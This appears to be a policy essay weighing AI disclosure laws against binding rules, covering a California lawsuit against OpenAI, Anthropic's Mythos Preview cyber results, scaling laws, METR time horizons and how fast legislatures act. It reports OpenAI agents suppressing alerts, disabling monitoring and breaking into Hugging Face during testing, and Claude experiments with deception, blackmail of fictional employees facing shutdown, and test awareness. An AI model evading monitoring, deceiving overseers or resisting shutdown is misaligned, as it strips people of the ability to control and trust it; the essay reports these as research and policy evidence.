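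The agents also did their damage during testing, so a report tied to the model's release would have come too late. SB 53 covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, but the state normally receives summaries of those risks every three months, and the summaries are confidential.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures are allegations, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. Investigators learned of the undisclosed incidents after the state opened an inquiry and served a subpoena, which suggests that the power to demand documents matters at least as much as a duty to publish them.

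The public cannot request the incident reports that developers file, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws. In California, people outside the government will rely mainly on an anonymized yearly summary that combines the cases, starting in January 2027. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker, and companies may be more candid with officials if they know competitors will not read their reports. But secrecy also weakens the claim that publicity will keep developers careful, at least for the incidents that matter most.

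### The case for giving disclosure more time

Defenders of these laws can fairly say that Amodei gave up on them early. A Brookings article on SB 53 describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. By December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months, and the other two had not yet taken effect. The audits, the most promising addition, will not begin until 2028.

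The lawsuit against OpenAI is also some evidence that published promises can have legal force. The claims Xinhua describes rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's own reports, including its October announcement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it had been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

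Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. SB 53 itself allows the attorney general to seek only a fine, but it leaves other laws in place. If he wins, disclosure combined with ordinary consumer protection law might produce something close to binding regulation of a particular company. This route is slow, though. The suit came about four months after the attack, and no one knows how the court will rule. The suit may also lead developers to publish less, because the most candid reports are the easiest to use as evidence against them. A legal duty to disclose helps prevent this, but only for the information the law covers, and OpenAI's reports on its agents seem to have gone further than SB 53 required.

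Defenders can also point to a CSIS comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, which found that the strictest bills had failed while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. Legislators often removed the strict parts before a bill passed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments to SB 53, made to meet opponents' concerns, dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

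This is good evidence about what could pass in 2025, but it does not show that what passed was enough. CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator, and thinks that only a binding law can guarantee the kind of restraint Anthropic showed with Mythos. It does not want to replace disclosure, though. Continuing reports can reveal problems that a test before release would miss because they appear only after people start using the model. Amodei would probably agree, since he wants binding rules in addition to disclosure.

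It is too early to say whether a modest law like SB 53 makes stronger ones more likely, because the two states that followed California went in different directions. Anthropic's plan in 2025 assumed that disclosure would produce evidence, and that evidence would lead to better rules. But after California settled on a mild text, New York cut its own bill back to match, which CSIS suggests was a "lock-in effect" of SB 53. Illinois then started from the same text and added audits, despite what NYU's center calls a fierce technology lobby, which Anthropic did not join.

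The laws provide for their own revision, but the process is slow. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, and the legislature would then have to act on that advice. New York's new office will first report on incidents and recommend changes to the law in 2028, and the Illinois agency will do the same by January 2029. Someone who expects AI to advance gradually could reasonably wait for these reports, but on Amodei's timetable, powerful AI could arrive before Illinois publishes its first one.

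## January to May 2026: the evidence said to have changed the case

Amodei published the roughly 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, about four and a half months before he called for binding rules. He asks what should worry a national security adviser if a "country of geniuses", his term for powerful AI, suddenly appeared. He lists five concerns: the geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, terrorists might hire them, a dictator or a company might use them to seize power, their work might cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change might destabilize the world.

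Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, pointed out that Amodei had been giving most of the essay's warnings for years, though the essay used starker language and sometimes shorter timelines. Kahn thought the essay also served as marketing, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win business customers, but he did not accuse Amodei of being insincere.

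### Transparency first, as late as January

The January essay still puts transparency legislation first. Amodei writes that laws like California's and New York's are the right place to start in addressing the risk that AI systems act against human wishes. He recommends the same start for biological weapons, with more targeted laws to follow once the thresholds of risk are clearer. He sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but says this would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work.

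He gave the same answer in an interview that day. According to Axios' *Tuesday's science stories* (2026), he wanted Congress to pass transparency legislation, cut off sales of Nvidia chips and other products that help China, and get ready to tax future AI trillionaires. In an interview at the end of February, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called on Congress to set guardrails on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects of his dispute with the Pentagon. He said technology was outpacing the law, as he later did in June about frontier models. He therefore seems to have changed his mind about frontier models between late January and early June.

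Biology was a partial exception. Amodei wrote in January that the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons "may be approaching soon", and one of his arguments already supported going further than disclosure. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous biological answers, and on some models they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of serving users. No law required any company to keep such classifiers, and a disclosure law would not change that. Amodei feared that competitors would drop them to save money, and that no single company could prevent this by behaving well.

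In January, Amodei ranked cyber attacks well below biology as a danger. He wrote that they were much less likely to kill people and that defenders had at least some hope of keeping up with attackers if they invested enough. He did expect AI-led attacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems, and some had already happened, including a large state-backed espionage campaign. Yet the evidence that he says changed the case in June concerned cyber risk.

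### What Anthropic announced

That evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker break into a system, steal its data or shut it down. Over a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

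One of these flaws was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers of both programs fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

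Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The goal was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software, which often relies on volunteers.

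Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

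Most of the partners' findings were still secret, so the figures for open-source software are easier to check. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were high or critical.

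Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Several maintainers were overloaded and asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic said it was still holding the model back because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to keep people from misusing such a model. It expected many companies to have equally capable models soon.

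### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes two kinds of its own experiments in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025.

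The second kind is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another simulated network, meant to resemble an industrial site.

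About a month later, AISI had access to a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version took over the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

These tests confirm much of what Anthropic announced, but AISI noted their limits. It had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The first finding is worrying because many hospitals, schools and small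 firms probably have weak defenses, but it does not show that the model could bring down a large bank or a power grid.

### How officials and banks reacted

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He played it down, saying the bankers were in town that day anyway. The following week, Goldman Sachs's chief executive told analysts the bank was "supplementing"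 its defenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026).

This supports Amodei's claim that AI models now have strategic consequence, at least in the sense that senior officials changed their schedules because of one. It is weaker as independent evidence of the danger, because Anthropic had been briefing US officials about the model before the announcement, and they were presumably relying largely on what the company told them.

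### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day after Amodei's June essay, is the most useful attempt to settle the question. It separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). An attacker needs to do both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

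Epoch found that Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. It combined about fifteen tests into a single index and estimated that the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch thinks that people who saw no difference between the two models were mostly looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

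The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Together, 21 large software organizations reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a security startup, says that some small models that anyone can download recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This result probably overstates the small models' ability somewhat, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program if someone has already pointed to the right place.

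The test on curl is harder to dismiss. Curl is a widely used tool for transferring data, and its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Of the five problems Mythos Preview reported, only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws any better than the earlier tools had. But Mozilla's tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with Schneier's flat denial, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Epoch thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws mattered.

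Later figures supported both sides. In May, Coopersmith (2026) relayed Anthropic's count to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched, though it now counted the work of all its Claude models. The patched share had doubled from about 6 percent to 12 percent but was still low. Outside firms had by then reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94 percent to be real. However, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws to maintainers without that check, so the 94 percent figure does not cover most of what it disclosed.

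*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is an audit of the project's public record about five months in, done for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic's dashboard also counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity still considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws, but he objects to the bookkeeping. Amodei's case would be stronger if Anthropic's numbers were consistent.

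Skeptics have also pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe followed. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the April version of Mythos Preview, which was better at exploiting flaws and which only vetted organizations could use. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

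The claim that other models can match Mythos undercuts Anthropic's boast of a unique breakthrough, but it also implies a greater danger to the public. If several companies, or even free models, already have much of this ability, one company's decision to hold its model back protects people much less. Amodei's argument for binding rules depends on dangerous abilities being real and spreading, not on Anthropic being ahead.

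### What a cyber result says about biology

Amodei writes in the June essay that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of global and national strategic consequence. That is too strong a claim about attacks on well-defended systems, which AISI had not tested. But a tool that finds serious flaws in every major operating system matters to any government, whatever its success rate against well-defended systems.

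The next step, that biological risks "may soon follow", is less well supported, though part of the reasoning is good. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability in programming and reasoning, so making a model better at ordinary work may also make it more dangerous. If that happened with software, it could also happen with biology.

But software suits AI models unusually well. A model can run a program, see at once whether an attack works, and try again thousands of times. Epoch thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises so few false alarms. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment, practical skill and weeks or months of work, and a mistake may not show up until much later. A jump in hacking ability is therefore only weak evidence of a similar jump in what a novice can do in a laboratory.

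*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested the second question directly in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial's result fits poorly with Amodei's report a month earlier that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He gave no details of the measurements, which may have covered planning and knowledge more than laboratory work. The trial is also a reason to be careful with his 2023 forecast about biological weapons, because a model can describe a step that a novice still cannot carry out.

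The trial does not rule out the danger. With only 153 participants, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Amodei is also worried about people with some scientific training, who might get more out of a model than novices do. The models tested were almost a year old when he published the June essay, which is a long time in this field.

Later models have changed the picture somewhat, though the evidence comes mainly from developers. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. These judgments make Amodei's "may soon follow" look more plausible than it did in June. But a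 company's assessment of its own model is a different kind of evidence from a laboratory trial, and governments would learn more if the trial were repeated with current models.

In the January essay, Amodei raises what he considers the best objection, that few people may want to attempt an attack even if a model could guide them through the whole process. The work would take months, the attacker might be infected, and many violent people are impulsive. He answers that this is flimsy protection because one successful attack is enough. He also notes that barriers outside the AI models are weak. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. That is a good reason to require screening of DNA orders, which Amodei supports and which would help whether or not AI models get better at biology.

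The response to Mythos will be a poor guide to handling biological risks if they arrive. Anthropic could give software companies a head start because the companies could use the same model to find and fix their flaws. People cannot be made immune to a pathogen in two weeks, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than copying a dangerous set of instructions. Amodei writes in a footnote to the June essay that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. The cyber evidence is little help in predicting how soon biological risks will come, but this difference is a reason to want the power to block a release before they do.

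### What it says about loss of control

Mythos Preview is relevant to loss of control because a model that can break into computers could do more damage if it ever acted against its developer, and might be harder to contain. The tests do not show that Mythos Preview would act against its developer on its own, since AISI had told it to attack.

Amodei has to rely on other evidence for that question. In January he described laboratory experiments with Claude. In one, Claude deceived Anthropic employees after training on data suggesting that the company was evil. In another, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and models from other leading developers often did the same. Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps by accident, and that one of the results came from Anthropic's real training environments.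 He also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognize that it was being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

These are real warning signs, but Amodei wrote in January that nobody knew for sure whether such risks would become serious, and he rejected the idea that disaster was inevitable or even the default. Nothing about Mythos Preview resolves that uncertainty. Better evidence came only in July, after the June essay, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

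By the standard Amodei set in January, cyber attacks were the only risk that was "clearly here" in June. From Mythos Preview, he had concrete evidence of danger and enough detail to write rules about hacking. For biology and loss of control, he had forecasts, experiments and one discouraging trial.

Amodei can still defend mandatory testing for all of them. A government would need proof that a model is dangerous to block its release, but not to require that someone test it. This argument is sensible, and probably better than the claim that the evidence has come in. But it depends more on precaution than on anything that happened between January and June, and he could have made it in 2024.

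## June 2026: is AI really faster than legislation?

Precaution is urgent only if a danger could arrive before a law against it does. Amodei supports his claim about how fast AI is advancing mainly with scaling laws, and he gives no figures for the speed of lawmaking.

### From a scaling law to an exponential

The scaling law that Amodei helped to find in 2020 is a power law, which behaves very differently from the exponential growth in ability that he describes. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, if a developer divides a compute budget sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the prediction error, or loss, L falls with compute C roughly as

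L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The 11 percent cut in loss from ten times the compute follows from this, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The relation held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, across which the loss fell by only about 60 percent.

The curve cannot keep falling forever, either. Kaplan and his colleagues saw no sign of it flattening but expected it to do so before the loss reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the law a minimum loss that no amount of compute can get below. It also warns that the slope differs from one setting to another, so a scaling law is a fit to data from a particular setting, not a theorem.

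Amodei's claim requires several assumptions beyond this curve. One is that compute keeps growing exponentially. If it grows fourfold every year, which is close to what Epoch AI estimated for frontier models in 2024, the loss falls by about 7 percent a year. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow that growth, and AI progress with it, even if the scaling law holds perfectly. Better algorithms help because they reach the same loss with less compute.

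Another assumption is that small cuts in error produce large gains in what a model can do. This is plausible for long tasks. If a model gets 2 percent of its steps wrong, and one wrong step ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 1 percent, that rises to 69 steps, and at half a percent to 138. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, and loss on text is not the same as an error rate per step, but the example shows how abilities could grow rapidly while loss falls slowly.

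Training has also changed since 2020. Much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. Kaplan's law describes learning to predict text and does not cover reinforcement learning.

Finally, "exponential" means nothing without a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Every available measure tracks something related to ability, and the shape of the curve depends on which one you pick. His objection is correct, so Amodei's sentence about scaling laws cannot establish step 1 of the argument by itself. Particular measures can still show whether AI is quickly getting better at things that matter to a legislator.

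### Task lengths and index points

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

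*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published six days before Amodei's essay, uses METR's figures to show growth in the length of tasks AI can do. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. The three examples alone imply a doubling about every three months, which suggests that a handful of models is too few to estimate the trend reliably.

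Forecasters have tended to guess too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March she thought this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Its range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

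METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models came to handle tasks of several days by the end of the year, as Anthropic had suggested in June that they might.

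For the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen steadily, but linearly rather than exponentially. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The same models can still show exponential growth in task length if task length doubles every few points. Progress has recently been faster. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead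 of the earlier trend.

The most serious challenge to these charts is about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. The benchmark trend implied that the best model on 1 September should have been able to do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam's ratios gave a figure of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 inside Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

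A gap of more than a hundredfold matters, but part of it may come from the method. Some tasks that employees give an AI are impossible or badly described, and if more than a fifth are, no model can reach an 80 percent success rate at any task length. Employees probably also assign harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real work and compares its human testers to new hires who do not know the project.

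Which measure matters depends on what the law is for. Naam's argument is highly relevant to planning for unemployment, because most jobs depend on context and have vague goals. Breaking into a computer system is much more like one of METR's tasks, since the attacker knows at once whether it worked. METR's steeper curve is therefore probably more relevant to cyberattacks, the risk Amodei was most certain about in June.

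### AI that helps build AI

The gap in speed that Amodei describes between AI and legislation would grow much wider if AI sped up its own development. Anthropic's own June paper, *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

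One test is easier to interpret because Anthropic repeats it with each new model. Anthropic gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to get the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because the goal is fixed and success is measured by running time, this is among the easiest kinds of AI research to check.

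Anthropic also tested judgment by picking 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showing a model only the work up to that point, and asking it what to do next. A second model, which knew how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic picked 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

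Faster parts do not add up to an equally faster whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. If AI made 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the laboratory would work about 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic has already reached this limit because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

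METR later had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the evidence from public models alone is weaker, because it could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate.

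Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but legislators must still take the most important number in Amodei's argument largely on trust.

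Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The model had scored above the company's trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

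Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so he may have meant useful help and not a measurable change in the rate of progress. The October report is better evidence because it rests on an index and not on an executive's impression.

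OpenAI takes a position somewhere in between. Its *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announces that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It also warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. OpenAI published a follow-up in November with "the jagged frontier" in its title.

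So step 1 of Amodei's argument holds even if AI isn't speeding up its own development. Models are getting better very quickly at work that a computer can check, and three leading developers disagree about whether AI is now accelerating that progress.

### How long laws take

Official statistics make Congress look faster than it is. A bill dies if it hasn't passed by the end of the two-year Congress, and its supporters have to start again. Every enacted bill therefore officially took less than two years, even if Congress had been arguing about the subject for ten. Counting from the first bill or formal proposal is fairer.

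| Law | First bill or proposal | Became law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act (pandemic relief) | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (bank rescue) | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| Federal Aviation Act | 21 May 1958 | 23 August 1958 | 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Under 9 months |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (intimate images, including AI fakes) | June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 11 months |
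| CHIPS and Science Act | June 2020 | 9 August 2022 | 26 months |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | June 1933 | 25 June 1938 | 5 years |

These are well-known laws, not a random sample, and they leave out the most common outcome, which is that no law passes. Congress, for example, has debated a general privacy law for decades without enacting one.

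A law can take effect months after it is signed. SB 53, California's first frontier AI law, took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it and 23 months after Senator Wiener introduced its failed predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing images.

The EU AI Act is the example that best supports Amodei's argument. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but an EU amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties is now due to begin more than six and a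 half years after the proposal, though the EU agreed on the delay in only about eight months.

At the other end of the table, Congress acted within days when banks were failing or a pandemic was closing businesses. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislative procedure therefore allows laws to pass very quickly, and they usually take years because legislators take that long to agree. But most emergency laws provide money or give existing agencies more power. A law on frontier models would need people who can test the models, and few governments have many such people. The Transportation Security Administration is an encouraging exception, because Congress created it in November 2001 and within a year it had taken over passenger screening at American airports.

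### Laws that waited for disasters

Amodei's own models for AI regulation, aircraft and drugs, have an awkward history for someone who wants to act early.

American drug law began with something like a disclosure rule. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and mislabeled medicines but did not require anyone to test a drug for safety. Congress began considering a stronger bill in 1933 but could not agree on it. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Inspectors could seize the product only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the stalled bill in June 1938, requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

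Even then, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962 thalidomide, a sedative, turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market. Within months, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get the agency's explicit approval before selling it.

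Supporters of the Federal Aviation Act also had deaths to point to. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people. Congress first voted for better equipment. After two more collisions in April and May 1958, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). President Eisenhower signed it three months after it was introduced and 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

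The same history has better precedents for Amodei. The government has certified aircraft since the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The aviation industry wanted that law because it thought people would not fly in large numbers without federal safety rules, which resembles Anthropic's position. Thalidomide was mostly a near miss for Americans, yet it led Congress to act quickly, and Mythos Preview could in principle have the same effect. But usually a bill waits for years and then passes within months of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe with a biological weapon could be far worse than one with a poisonous medicine.

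### What grows while a bill waits

A simple formula puts the two speeds together. If some measure of ability doubles every d months and a law takes T months, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If a law takes 24 months from the first bill to entry into force, and AI models can do one-hour tasks when the bill appears, their successors would be doing much longer tasks by the time the law applies. At the older doubling time of seven months, those tasks would be about 11 hours long. At four months they would be 64 hours long, and at METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, about 100 hours.

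By the same formula, with a doubling time of four months, cutting the legislative process from 24 months to 12 reduces the factor from 64 to 8. Passing a law a year earlier changes the comparison more than any change a legislature could make to its text.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which a model reaches a given level by only about five months.

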